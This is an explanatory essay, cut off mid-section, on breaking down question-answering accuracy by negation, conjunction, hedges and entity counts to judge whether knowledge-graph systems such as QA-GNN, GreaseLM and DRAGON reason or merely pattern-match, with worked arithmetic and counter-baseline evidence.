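# Breaking down question-answering accuracy by negation, conjunction, hedges and entity counts as a test of reasoning

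## What the method is and where it came from

To test whether a question-answering model reasons, some researchers sort its test questions by wording. They measure the model's accuracy on questions that contain "not", "and" or "maybe", or that name many things, and compare that with its accuracy on other questions or with another model's accuracy. They worry that the model may be pattern matching, which means choosing an answer from surface associations between wording and answers without using the relations the question states. The practice took its present form in three papers from 2021 and 2022, written by overlapping groups centred on Stanford University.

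*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a question from CommonsenseQA, a collection of questions about everyday knowledge. The question asks what a round brush is an example of "if it is not used for hair", and the paper shows two of its answer choices, "hair brush" and "art supply". RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, picked "hair brush". QA-GNN, the system the paper introduces, picked "art supply", which is correct. Round brushes and hair often appear together in text, so a model that relies on that association will pick "hair brush" whether or not the question contains a "not".

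CommonsenseQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers on which researchers compare models. Its questions are multiple choice: each has five options and one of them is correct, so blind guessing scores about 20 percent. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. The "not" in the round-brush question is a marker, a feature visible in the wording. Someone who collects all the questions with that marker and scores them separately has made a slice, and the arithmetic is short:

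accuracy on a slice = questions in the slice answered correctly ÷ all questions in the slice

Most of the published analyses go one step further and ask how much better a new model does than an older or plainer one, the baseline. The difference is the gain:

gain on a slice = new model's accuracy on the slice − baseline's accuracy on the same slice

The researchers want to measure the reasoning steps a question needs, but these are harder to detect than the markers. A reasoning step, or hop, is one inference or lookup on the way to the answer. To answer the round-brush question, for example, a person might rule out hair, think of something else one does with a round brush, and then name the class of things that people use for that. CommonsenseQA doesn't record which steps its questions need, or how many, so the researchers use the marker as a proxy. Counting questions with "not" in them takes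 seconds, but the count may or may not have much to do with reasoning.

The three papers break down accuracy on two benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. CommonsenseQA has 12,102 questions. Its official test answers are not public, and researchers can check predictions against them only once every two weeks, through a leaderboard. The papers therefore mostly use an "in-house" split of the data from an earlier paper by Lin and colleagues, with a training set, a development set for choosing settings and a test set for the final score. OpenBookQA is smaller, with 5,957 questions on elementary science and four options each. One question asks which of four objects would let the most heat through, and the options include a pair of jeans and a steel spoon. The benchmark also comes with an "open book" of scientific facts, which some researchers give to their models and others withhold.

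### Why adding a knowledge graph raised the question

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network in which each node is an entity, such as Paris or a round brush, and each edge is a relation between two entities, such as "in" or "used for". All three papers use ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge with 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges. Joining such a graph to a language model can raise accuracy by supplying facts that the model did not learn from text, but the researchers also wanted to improve reasoning. In *GREASELM*, Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022) objected that language models trained on a benchmark often rely on simple and sometimes spurious patterns when they should combine the question with background knowledge. Yasunaga and colleagues argued that graphs are better suited than language models to structured reasoning, including negation. A higher overall score is weak evidence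 of better reasoning, since extra facts could also produce it, so the researchers needed questions on which reasoning should make a difference.

For the QA-GNN paper they had one test in which the reasoning was explicit. They trained the system to execute logical queries on FB15k, a dataset cut from an older knowledge graph called Freebase. Their example of such a query asks for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup:

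∃V: Located(Europe, V) ∧ ¬Held(World Cup, V) ∧ President(V, A)

Here V is a country and A is the answer. The formula shows the negation and the number of lookups. On queries of this sort, a version with only a language model scored 15 on Hit@3, which measures how often a right answer appears among the top three guesses, while Yasunaga and colleagues got 40 with QA-GNN. They took this as a reason to expect that the graph would also help with complex questions in ordinary language. Those questions have no formula, so the researchers had to judge their complexity from the wording.

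### Negation and entity counts

QA-GNN scores each answer choice separately. It joins the question and the choice into one text, finds the ConceptNet entities mentioned there, and extracts the part of the graph that lies on paths of up to two hops between those entities. Many of these nodes are off-topic, so the system ranks them by the probability that the language model gives to each node's name in the context of the question and the choice, and keeps the top 200.

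Up to this point the procedure resembles earlier work, apart from the ranking. Yasunaga and colleagues also added a node for the text itself and connected it to every entity the text mentions. Over five rounds, each node updates its representation with weighted messages from its neighbours, so the wording can change how the system treats an entity in the graph. The final score for a choice combines the language model's representation of the text, the updated text node and a summary of the whole subgraph.

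This design gave the authors a specific reason to care about "not", because if a negation in the text can reach the node for "hair", the system can discount hair. They found roughly this in the round-brush question when they looked at the attention weights, which set how strongly one node draws on another. The text node's attention was diffuse in the first round, but by the last it was strong on "round brush" and weak on "hair".

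One worked example proves little, but the authors also collected the questions in the in-house test set that contain negation words such as "no", "nothing" and "unlikely". They compared QA-GNN with RoBERTa-large, which has no graph, and with KagNet and MHGRN, two earlier systems that use the graph but do not let text and graph update each other. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the gain over RoBERTa in parentheses.

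| Model | All test questions | Questions with negation |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 68.7 | 54.2 |
| KagNet | 69.0 (+0.3) | 54.2 (+0.0) |
| MHGRN | 71.1 (+2.4) | 54.8 (+0.6) |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 (+4.7) | 58.8 (+4.6) |
| QA-GNN, text node cut off from the graph | 71.5 (+2.8) | 55.1 (+0.9) |

Yasunaga and colleagues emphasized the right-hand column. On questions with negation, the earlier systems gained at most 0.6 points over RoBERTa, while QA-GNN gained 4.6, which they described as "suggesting its strength in structured reasoning". To test the cause, they removed the edges between the text node and the graph, as shown in the bottom row. Accuracy on negation fell from 58.8 to 55.1, close to MHGRN's, and they concluded that jointly updating the text and graph is what helps. They supported this with a handful of questions edited by hand to add or drop a "not". The paper's abstract says that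 QA-GNN can handle negation correctly.

The same paper also breaks down accuracy by number of entities, for a different purpose. An entity mention is a stretch of text that a program links to an entry in the knowledge graph, and the more mentions a question has, the larger the subgraph that the system retrieves. The system retrieved an average of 90 nodes for questions with up to ten entities and 160 for questions with more than ten. The researchers suspected that earlier systems handled the larger graphs poorly, and that ranking nodes by relevance would fix this.

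| Model | Up to 10 entities | More than 10 entities |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 68.4 | 70.0 |
| MHGRN | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| QA-GNN without relevance ranking | 72.8 | 71.5 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4 | 73.5 |

MHGRN does 1.4 points worse on the questions with more entities. For the full QA-GNN the difference nearly disappears, and Yasunaga and colleagues concluded that the ranking helps when the retrieved graph is large and noisy. They did not claim here that a question with more entities takes more reasoning, an interpretation that came a year later.

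Others soon began to report accuracy on negation questions as standard. In *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2022) called QA-GNN the first work to deal with negative questions and compared their own system, DRGN, with its published scores. At every layer, DRGN computes how relevant each pair of nodes is to each other, which lets it add connections that ConceptNet lacks. DRGN scored 60.1 on the negation questions, against 58.8 for QA-GNN and 54.2 for RoBERTa, and they called the 5.9-point gain over RoBERTa a "huge boost". (The overall test score listed beside DRGN's negation score is 75.0, but their main results give 74.0 for the same model and benchmark.) They too drew a conclusion about mechanism, that the system benefits from weighing how relevant the question's meaning is to each entity in the graph.

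### Prepositional phrases and hedges

GreaseLM keeps the general plan of QA-GNN but changes where the text and the graph interact. Zhang and colleagues objected that QA-GNN compresses the whole question into a single vector before combining it with the graph, which may lose fine distinctions in the wording. In their system for CommonsenseQA, the text first passes through 19 ordinary language-model layers, then through five mixed layers. In each mixed layer, a special token on the text side and a special node on the graph side pool their information and pass it back, so the language model keeps updating its representation of every word using information from the graph. On the in-house development questions, GreaseLM scored 78.5 percent, compared with 76.5 for QA-GNN and 73.1 for RoBERTa-large.

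*GreaseLM* (2022) then tested whether the improvement carried over to questions that need more complex reasoning. The researchers "had no gold structures from these datasets", meaning no annotation of the reasoning steps each question requires, so they used three proxies for complexity: the number of prepositional phrases in the question, the presence of a negation term, and the presence of a hedge, a word that signals uncertainty or partial truth, such as "sometimes" or "maybe".

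Their argument for prepositional phrases is the most developed of the three. They treated each phrase as a constraint that the answer has to meet. Their example question asks where a weasel's thin body and short legs help it to burrow after prey. The options include a tree and a viking ship, and the answer is a rabbit warren. By their count, the question has three prepositional phrases ("to easier burrow", "after prey" and "in a what"). They conceded that in some questions a phrase adds no constraint needed to choose the answer. They gave less of an argument for negation and hedging terms, which pick out questions with an explicit denial or an expression of uncertainty and which they grouped under "semantic nuance".

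*GreaseLM* is the only one of the three founding papers to print how many questions each slice holds.

| Slice | Number of questions | RoBERTa-large | QA-GNN | GreaseLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prepositional phrases | 210 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| 1 prepositional phrase | 429 | 72.3 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| 2 prepositional phrases | 316 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 80.4 |
| 3 prepositional phrases | 171 | 74.3 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
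| 4 prepositional phrases | 59 | 69.5 | 81.4 | 84.7 |
| Negation | 83 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 69.9 |
| Hedge | 167 | 70.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 |

The first five rows divide questions by their number of prepositional phrases and total 1,185 questions. The last two rows overlap with these, so a question with two prepositional phrases and a "never" counts in both groups. All the questions come from the CommonsenseQA development set. The QA-GNN paper broke down the test set instead, which is one reason RoBERTa scores 63.8 on negation here and 54.2 there.

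GreaseLM leads in every row but the first. From the negation and hedge rows, the GreaseLM paper concludes that the system "handles contexts with nuanced constraints". QA-GNN and GreaseLM are about level on questions without prepositional phrases, but GreaseLM is ahead on questions that contain them, which the paper attributes to the system's deeper mixing of text and graph. Unexpectedly, both graph systems also beat RoBERTa by nine or ten points on questions without prepositional phrases, which should contain few constraints to reason about. The paper suggests that some of these questions may take little reasoning but require a specific piece of common knowledge that RoBERTa had not learned, such as what a bully is known for.

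The GreaseLM paper, like the QA-GNN paper, examines attention weights as well as accuracy. One development question mentions a bug, a windshield and the word "unlikely". GreaseLM correctly answered "airplane", while QA-GNN answered "motor vehicle". In GreaseLM, attention to "bug" rose through the middle layers and fell again by the last, while in QA-GNN it kept rising. The GreaseLM paper interprets the first pattern as closer to what a reader would do on reaching "unlikely". Its conclusion names negation and hedging as kinds of textual nuance on which the analysis showed improvement.

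### Conjunction and the eight slices

The third paper has the largest table and makes the strongest claims from it. Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, took the GreaseLM architecture as it was and changed the training. QA-GNN and GreaseLM first meet the knowledge graph when they train on a benchmark's questions. The new system, DRAGON, meets it earlier, during pretraining, the long general phase in which a model learns from raw material with no questions or answers in it. The authors took passages from a collection of online books, matched each to a piece of ConceptNet with up to 200 nodes, hid 15 percent of the words and 15 percent of the edges, and trained the system to restore both. The quantity that training minimises is the sum of the two errors:

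total loss = loss on hidden words + loss on hidden edges

The system was meant to learn to use the graph to fill in words, and the text to fill in edges. For a fair comparison, RoBERTa also received extra pretraining on the same books for the same number of steps, without the graph. DRAGON scored highest on all nine commonsense benchmarks tested. On CommonsenseQA it scored 76.0, against 74.2 for GreaseLM and 68.7 for RoBERTa. On OpenBookQA, where the models saw only the question and none of the science facts, DRAGON scored 72.0, GreaseLM 66.9 and RoBERTa 64.9.

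Yasunaga and colleagues pooled the development questions of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA for the slices. They kept the markers from the two earlier papers and added conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

| Slice | RoBERTa | QA-GNN | GreaseLM | DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 61.7 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Conjunction | 70.9 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| Hedge | 68.6 | 74.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
| No prepositional phrases | 67.6 | 72.1 | 75.6 | 79.1 |
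| 1 prepositional phrase | 71.0 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| 2 prepositional phrases | 71.1 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| 3 prepositional phrases | 73.1 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 80.9 |
| More than 10 entities | 74.5 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 83.5 |

These scores are not directly comparable to those in the GreaseLM table, even for slices with the same name, because the two benchmarks differ in subject and number of answer options, and RoBERTa has had extra training.

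The DRAGON paper defines what each marker means more firmly than the earlier papers had. It says that negation or conjunction "indicates logical multi-step reasoning", that more prepositional phrases or entity mentions indicate more reasoning steps or constraints, and that hedges indicate complex textual nuance. Entity counts have a new meaning here, because a long list of entities was treated in 2021 as a sign of a large, noisy graph that was harder for the system to search, and is now treated as a sign of harder reasoning. Negation had been treated as one form of structured reasoning that a system might or might not handle, and it now indicates that a question takes several steps. The paper gives no separate argument for these readings, beyond noting that it builds on the two earlier papers.

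Their conclusions were equally firm. DRAGON beats RoBERTa on every slice, by 13.5 points on negation (rounded to 14 in the text), and they wrote that this "confirms that our joint language-knowledge pretraining boosts reasoning performance". QA-GNN and GreaseLM improve only moderately on RoBERTa on some slices, such as conjunction and questions with two or three prepositional phrases, where DRAGON's gains are larger. They inferred that pretraining on more varied data had taught DRAGON more general reasoning abilities than training on a benchmark's questions could. A version of the claim appears in the abstract, as a gain of 10 percent on questions involving long contexts or multi-step reasoning. Here too they traced attention weights through several question variations they had made themselves, and they suggested that the system uses the graph as a scaffold for reasoning.

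### The move to large language models

All of these systems are very small by present standards. QA-GNN, GreaseLM and DRAGON each have about 360 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers fine-tuned each one, or trained it further, on a benchmark's training questions before testing it on the rest. All three only score the answer options and don't write out an answer or any reasoning. Larger models were already ahead of them at the time. Yasunaga and colleagues listed QA-GNN at 76.1 on CommonsenseQA's official leaderboard and UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters, at 79.1. A far simpler network that does little more than count edges in the graph soon beat QA-GNN too. The way of arguing from these scores is still in use, though the scores themselves are out of date.

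CommonsenseQA stopped being a hard test some time ago. By 2022, Xu and colleagues had written *Human parity on CommonsenseQA*, which Yasunaga and colleagues cite in the DRAGON paper. Medical exam scores give some idea of the progress since then. On MedQA-USMLE, a set of four-choice practice questions for the United States medical licence, Zhang and colleagues reported 38.0 percent for QA-GNN and 38.5 for GreaseLM, where guessing gets 25. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tests four general-purpose models from 2025 on 793 questions from a different exam, Japan's national medical exam. Scores ranged from 95.6 percent (Grok-4) to 97.2 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro), with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in between, and all four models now have stronger successors.

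Researchers now break down large language models' accuracy by question wording, often using medical questions. In the founding papers, the breakdown mostly showed how far a new system beat a baseline on the same type of question. Large language models often have no natural baseline, and researchers tend instead to compare one model's accuracy on questions that contain a feature, such as negation, with its accuracy on questions that don't.

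*Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations* compares models' accuracy on questions with and without negation, using questions for specialists in ear, nose and throat medicine. GPT-4o got 60.0 percent of the negated questions right and 54.5 percent of the others, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini also did significantly better on negated questions. The differences were not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, three Gemini models and two of the three Claude models. The third Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, did 12.1 points worse on negated questions. Another exam study, *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, records several features of 282 questions modelled on Thailand's medical licensing exam, including negative wording, which appears in 24 of them.

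Length and negation also appear together as markers outside medicine. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on inferences from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly", and breaks the results down by whether the inference involves negation and whether it has more than three premises. Neither feature consistently lowered scores. Models with more than 90 percent accuracy overall mostly handled negation, though GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three of the negated patterns when given no worked examples. Results among weaker models varied so much from pattern to pattern that the paper attributes them to quirks of particular models rather than a general failure with negation.

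*What Makes a Good Query?* by Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) may be the largest study of this kind so far. The researchers had a language model tag 369,837 questions from 13 datasets, including OpenBookQA, for 17 features of wording known to trouble human readers. They also produced six paraphrases of each question and used an automatic score to count how many led GPT-4o to hallucinate, meaning to give a plausible but false answer. They labelled a question "safe" if none did, "borderline" if one to three did, and "risky" if four or more did.

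Watson and colleagues fitted a single regression instead of analyzing separate slices. It estimates how much each feature shifts the odds of a question landing in a riskier category, with the other features held fixed. Negation had an odds ratio of 1.36, meaning that a question with negation had 36 percent higher odds of landing in a riskier category than an otherwise similar question without it. The ratio for named entities was 1.01, which they could not distinguish from no effect. Some results make it harder to judge a question's difficulty from its surface features. Complex clause structure raised the odds (a ratio of 1.76), but a higher number of clauses lowered them (0.77).

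The paper is inconsistent about negation. Its introduction lists complex negation among the features with minimal association with hallucination, but its results section includes negation among those that raise the risk. The introduction may reflect the plain rank correlation between negation and risk, which is only 0.03.

All of this work sorts existing questions. The newest studies have begun to create contrasting prompts. For example, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses questions from six benchmarks to build pairs of prompts, one with the negation and one without.

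## What reasoning and pattern matching each predict

Marker results are easy to explain after the fact. Two groups split the CommonsenseQA development questions at seven entity mentions and got opposite results, yet each interpreted its result in its own system's favor. It is hard to think of a result that either would have counted against its system. In *JointLK* (2021), Sun, Shi and colleagues found that their system gained 2.0 points over QA-GNN on questions with more than seven entities and 1.0 on the rest. They suggested that it makes complex questions easier by removing irrelevant nodes. In *Relation-Aware Language-Graph Transformer for Question Answering* (2022), Park, Choi and colleagues found that their system, QAT, outscored a version built on an ordinary graph network by 3.7 points on questions with seven or fewer entities and by 0.2 on the others. They took the larger gain on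 the simpler questions to mean that QAT makes better use of the graph to reason.

The remedy is to write down, before slicing anything, which result would count for which hypothesis. That takes definitions and some arithmetic.

### Working definitions

Accuracy measures behaviour, so reasoning and pattern matching should be defined by behaviour too. A model reasons about a question if its answer depends on the relations the question states. When "used for hair" is changed to "not used for hair", a reasoning model changes its answer if the correct answer has changed, and otherwise keeps it. A pattern-matching model mostly keeps its answer in both cases, because nearly all the words are the same.

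Reasoning and pattern matching are two ends of a range. A model between them could learn a crude rule, such as avoiding the option most strongly associated with the other words whenever the question contains "not". It would be using the negation, and it would get the round-brush question right, but it would fail on a double negation. QA-GNN behaved this way on the few questions that Yasunaga and colleagues edited by hand. It changed its answers correctly when they added or dropped a single negation, but got the double negation wrong. These results fit both the crude rule and a system that handles negation properly but makes an error when there is a second one.

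A model can also use both reasoning and pattern matching on the same question. It might use associations to shortlist two options, then work through the question to choose between them. Or it may reason about some topics, such as brushes, and match patterns on others, such as weasels. The score for a slice averages over any such mixture.

### The predictions in numbers

Suppose a model gets each reasoning step right with probability r, the steps are independent, and it needs all k of them to reach the answer. Then

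accuracy on k-step questions = r^k

With r = 0.95 the model scores 95 percent on one-step questions, 86 percent on three-step questions and 77 percent on five-step questions. It is equally good at every step and still loses almost 18 points, so falling accuracy on longer questions is not a sign of pattern matching. (Lucky guesses soften the decline a little. If the model picks at random among five options whenever a step fails, the three figures become 96, 89 and 82.)

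The same formula also predicts gains. A weaker model with r = 0.90 scores 90, 73 and 59 percent, so the better model's gain grows from 5 points to 13 and then 18. This is roughly the pattern hoped for in the GreaseLM and DRAGON papers, and a system that reasons better should produce it. But a knowledge graph that only filled in missing facts would also raise r and widen the gain in the same way.

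A model that ignores negation behaves differently, because it loses only where the negation changes the answer. Say that half the slice is of that kind, and that the model gets 75 percent right on the other half and 10 percent on these:

0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 10 = 42.5 percent

Ten percent is worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing, because the option that would be right without the "not" is often on the list and the model picks it. Lin, Chen and colleagues described this failure in their own system in *KagNet* (2019). The stage that links text to the graph was insensitive to negation words, so the system could choose the opposite of the right answer. RoBERTa seems prone to it too, since Yasunaga and colleagues observed that it tended to keep its answer when they inserted or removed a negation.

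Finally, a model may exploit a cue that tends to occur with the marker. Suppose the wording of the correct option gives it away in 40 percent of the negated questions. A model that gets 95 percent of those right and 70 percent of all other questions right will score 80 percent on the negated questions and 70 percent on the rest.

| How the model answers | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
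| Reasons, 95% reliable per step; negation turns one step into three | 95 | 86 |
| Reasons, 75% reliable per step; negation turns one step into three | 75 | 42 |
| Reasons, 95% reliable per step; negation adds no steps | 95 | 95 |
| Ignores negation, which changes half the answers | 75 | 42.5 |
| Ignores negation, which changes a tenth of the answers | 75 | 68.5 |
| Ignores negation, which changes no answers | 75 | 75 |
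| Exploits a cue in 40% of negated questions | 70 | 80 |

The figures are invented, but reasoning and pattern matching can predict the same scores in real tests too. A model that reasons unreliably and one that ignores every "not" can both fall from 75 percent to about 42. Equal scores on questions with and without negation could mean that the model understood the negation and it added no work, or that the model ignored negations that made no difference. A higher score on negated questions suggests that the model is using a cue, but those questions might also happen to be on easier topics. Either could explain GPT-4o's better results on negated ear, nose and throat questions.

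Real scores are no easier to interpret. Hao, Xie and Zhang (2022), in *ACENet*, divided the CommonsenseQA development set into 1,107 questions without negation and 114 with it. QA-GNN scored 77.8 percent on the first group and 71.9 percent on the second, which is 82 of the 114. If QA-GNN reasons and each negation costs it one extra step, a reliability of 92.5 percent on that step accounts for the drop. If instead it ignores every negation, and gets 10 percent right where that matters, the drop requires only that the negation change the answer in about 10 of the 114 questions:

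104 × 0.778 + 10 × 0.10 ≈ 82 correct

Choosing between these accounts requires counting the questions in which negation changes the answer and analyzing them separately. A model that ignores negation should score below chance on these questions, and most of its errors should be the option that would be right without the "not". A reasoner's errors should be more scattered. It might sometimes misread the negation and choose that same wrong option, but a fairly reliable reasoner wouldn't do so on most of these questions. Asking each question with and without the negation tests the same difference more directly.

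### People also find negation hard

People presumably reason at least some of the time, and they also do worse on negated sentences. In *On the Process of Comparing Sentences against Pictures* (1972), the psychologists Herbert Clark and William Chase showed people a sentence such as "the star isn't above the plus" next to a picture and asked whether the sentence was true. People took over half a second longer on negative sentences than on affirmative ones, and they made more mistakes.

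Clark and Chase explained the delay with a step model much like the one above, with durations in place of probabilities. On their account, a person compares the picture with the positive core of the sentence ("the star is above the plus") and then reverses the verdict, and each operation adds its own time. The extra time comes from processing the negation, so a model that skipped the "not" altogether wouldn't take longer.

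Later work found something closer to pattern matching in people too. Fischler and colleagues, in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), recorded a brain response that grows when a word fits poorly with what came before. It was larger for "tree" in "a robin is not a tree" than for "bird" in "a robin is not a bird", although the first sentence is true and the second is false. This early response followed the association between the words, not the truth of the sentence. Nieuwland and Kuperberg, in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (2008), found that the response followed the truth when the negation had a natural purpose, as in a remark that with proper equipment scuba diving isn't very dangerous.

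A lower score on negated questions doesn't by itself show either that a model is pattern matching or that it handles negation as people do. People take longer when they read "not", but a model that scores its options in a single pass can't spend extra time on it.

### How far counting gets

Another way to test a claim about reasoning is to build a system that plainly can't do the reasoning and see whether it scores as well. *GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to the graph neural network (GNN), the component that passes messages between nodes in systems like QA-GNN.

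They began by analysing three existing systems, KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN, with a pruning method. Such methods are normally used to shrink networks, and this one adds a penalty during training that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The pruned systems were at least as accurate as the originals (73.6 against 73.4 for QA-GNN), so the removed weights were unnecessary for the score. In all three, the layers that take in the nodes' initial representations had shrunk almost to nothing. These representations encode what each node stands for, such as "hair". QA-GNN also didn't need its relevance scores as an input to the network, though it still used them to choose which nodes to retrieve. The hard part to prune was the edge encoder, which records the type of each relation and whether the nodes at its ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere.

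Wang and colleagues then built a graph module from what was left, the Graph Soft Counter. It works in four stages:

1. A tiny network gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on its relation type and the types of the two nodes it joins.
2. Every node starts at zero. The module adds each node's value to its outgoing edges, then sums the edges that arrive at each node.
3. It does this twice and reads off the total at a central node connected to the question and answer entities.
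4. It adds that total to RoBERTa's score for the same answer option.

final score of an option = RoBERTa's score for the text + the graph count

Only the tiny network in the first stage is trained, and the rest is addition. The experiments also included a cruder version, in which the occurrences of each kind of edge were counted by hand and fed to a small network. These are the accuracies on the in-house split of CommonsenseQA, with the spread across training runs for the test scores.

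| System | Learnable parameters in the graph part | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no graph | none | 73.07 | 68.69 (±0.56) |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 74.45 | 71.11 (±0.81) |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 76.54 | 73.41 (±0.92) |
| Hand-built edge count, up to two hops | not reported | 78.30 | 74.13 (±0.08) |
| Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 79.11 | 74.48 (±0.41) |

The counter's lead over QA-GNN on the test set is 1.07 points, or about 13 questions out of 1,241. That is too small to call it the better system, but a tie would be enough for the argument. On OpenBookQA, the counter scored 70.3 against 67.8, but this lead depends on a correction. The QA-GNN paper had reported 70.5, and Wang and colleagues recalculated the figure from the released results because the original came from the model that scored best on the test set. When the systems also received the science facts and used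 a language model suited to them, the counter led by 86.7 to 82.8.

The counter did best when its graph included only the entities mentioned in the question and the answer option, usually fewer than 32 nodes. Allowing up to 256 nodes, which added the intermediate concepts that a multi-step path would run through, lowered its score slightly to 73.9. If many of these questions needed the graph for a chain of inference through unmentioned concepts, leaving those concepts out should have lowered the score.

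Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Great Truths are Always Simple*, got a similar result with a different method. Their module has about 4,700 parameters and counts paths of up to two relations between question and answer entities. It erases the names of the nodes, so a path from "hair" to "brush" looks like any other path with the same relations. It scored 74.0 on the same test set. They also separated the two halves of QA-GNN and found that the graph half alone got no more than 60 percent of CommonsenseQA development questions right, while the text half got at least 70. In the system with the 3,000-parameter counter, most of the accuracy therefore comes from a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, and the count adds about six points.

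One likely reason counting edges helps is that the people who built CommonsenseQA drew its questions from ConceptNet, so the graph's links partly reflect how they made the questions.

### Corrupting the graph

If a system reasons over a knowledge graph, false facts in the graph should make its answers less accurate. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this on MHGRN and an older system, RN, in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They trained each system with the real ConceptNet, froze the system's weights, and then altered the graph before testing.

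They altered every edge in the graph in several ways. They swapped relations between edges at random, replaced each relation with the least plausible one available, and reconnected edges to unrelated nodes. In the most drastic case, they deleted all but ten edges. They also used reinforcement learning to train a program to replace relations so that the facts became implausible while the system's accuracy stayed high. These are the results for MHGRN with BERT-Base, a smaller language model than RoBERTa-large.

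| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original ConceptNet | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges reconnected to unrelated nodes | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| No graph in training or testing | 53.4 | 62.0 |

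Damaging the graph hardly changed MHGRN's score on OpenBookQA. With the graph almost empty, it still scored 5.6 points above the model that never had one, so those points can't have come from facts it looked up during the test. It also scored 66.4 when Raman and colleagues replaced its entire summary of the graph with zeros. Training alongside a graph may have improved the language model itself, or the two training runs may have differed for some other reason.

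On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple alteration removed the graph's benefit or pushed accuracy below what it was without the graph, so MHGRN was using something in the real relations. Only the trained program preserved part of the benefit, a little over half. That program was rewarded for keeping accuracy high, so it may have found relations that look absurd to a person but still carry the signal MHGRN had learned to use. The paper's general claim that the graph can be heavily corrupted without losing performance is therefore well supported on the other question set but only partly on CommonsenseQA.

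Raman and colleagues also examined the attention weights that the founding papers offered as evidence. They took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and showed three people the graph path with the highest attention weight for each answer option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CommonsenseQA paths from the real graph averaged 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, a system can evidently reach the right answer while attending to paths that a reader would find useless.

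### What the counter leaves open about negation

These experiments quite thoroughly refute the inference that if a system has an elaborate graph network and a higher overall score, the gain must come from the network's reasoning, because simple counts produce as large a gain. Wang and colleagues write cautiously that existing graph networks "may only carry out some simple reasoning such as counting". In slides for a 2022 conference, they added that the counter also beat other graph networks on MetaQA, a set of film questions that need up to three hops.

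A tie in accuracy does not establish that QA-GNN is itself a counter, since two systems can reach the same score by different means. The pruning results are better evidence on that point because they concern QA-GNN directly. The two systems could also tie overall but differ substantially on negation, where the case for QA-GNN's structured reasoning was strongest, because negated questions make up only about a tenth of the development set. Suppose the proportion is the same in the test set and the counter scored 55.1 on negation, like the version of QA-GNN with its text node cut off, compared with 58.8 for the full system. The counter could still reach its overall 74.5 by scoring 76.6 on the other questions, where QA-GNN would have 75.0.

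There is good reason to expect such a deficit. The counter's graph part receives only relation types and node types. "Used for hair" and "not used for hair" mention the same entities, so each option gets the same graph count in both cases unless the word "not" itself matches a node. Only RoBERTa can then respond to the difference. In QA-GNN, by contrast, the text node can pass the negation on to the graph.

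Nobody appears to have checked how the counters score on negated questions. Wang and colleagues published no breakdown by negation for their counter, and neither did Jiang and colleagues for their path counter. Park and colleagues list Wang's counter at 74.5 in their overall results, but their negation table compares QAT only with QA-GNN and JointLK. Hao and colleagues cite Wang's counter and build on its finding about edges, but compare negation scores only with QA-GNN and GreaseLM. Zheng and Kordjamshidi used KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN instead.

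The experiment would be quick, since the counter takes about two hours to train on one graphics card. If QA-GNN's gain on negation comes from its text node, the counter should score close to 55 on the in-house test questions with negation. A score near 59 would mean that a system whose graph part has no access to the "not" can achieve the same gain, so the gain would no longer be evidence that passing the negation to the graph is what helps.

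## Defining the markers and finding them in the text

A score on "questions with negation" depends on which questions are counted as negated. Of the 1,221 questions in the CommonsenseQA development set, *GreaseLM* reports 83 with negation, Hao and colleagues report 114, and *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports 184.

The choice of definition affects the results. QA-GNN correctly answered 66.2 percent of the 83 questions selected by the narrower definition and 71.9 percent of the 114 selected by the broader one. This 5.7-point difference is larger than the 3.7 points by which GreaseLM beat QA-GNN on the 83 questions, although some of it may come from separate training runs. If the 114 questions include all 83 and the runs are comparable, QA-GNN got 55 of the 83 right and 27 of the other 31, so the broader definition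 mostly added questions that QA-GNN answered correctly.

None of the three founding papers prints the full list of words it used to define its slices, so anyone repeating the analysis has to guess part of it. For negation, Yasunaga and colleagues give four examples ("no", "not", "nothing" and "unlikely"), and the GreaseLM and DRAGON papers give two ("no" and "never").

A program that searches for a marker can flag a question that doesn't contain it in the sense the researchers intend (a false hit), or it can miss a question that does.

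### Negation

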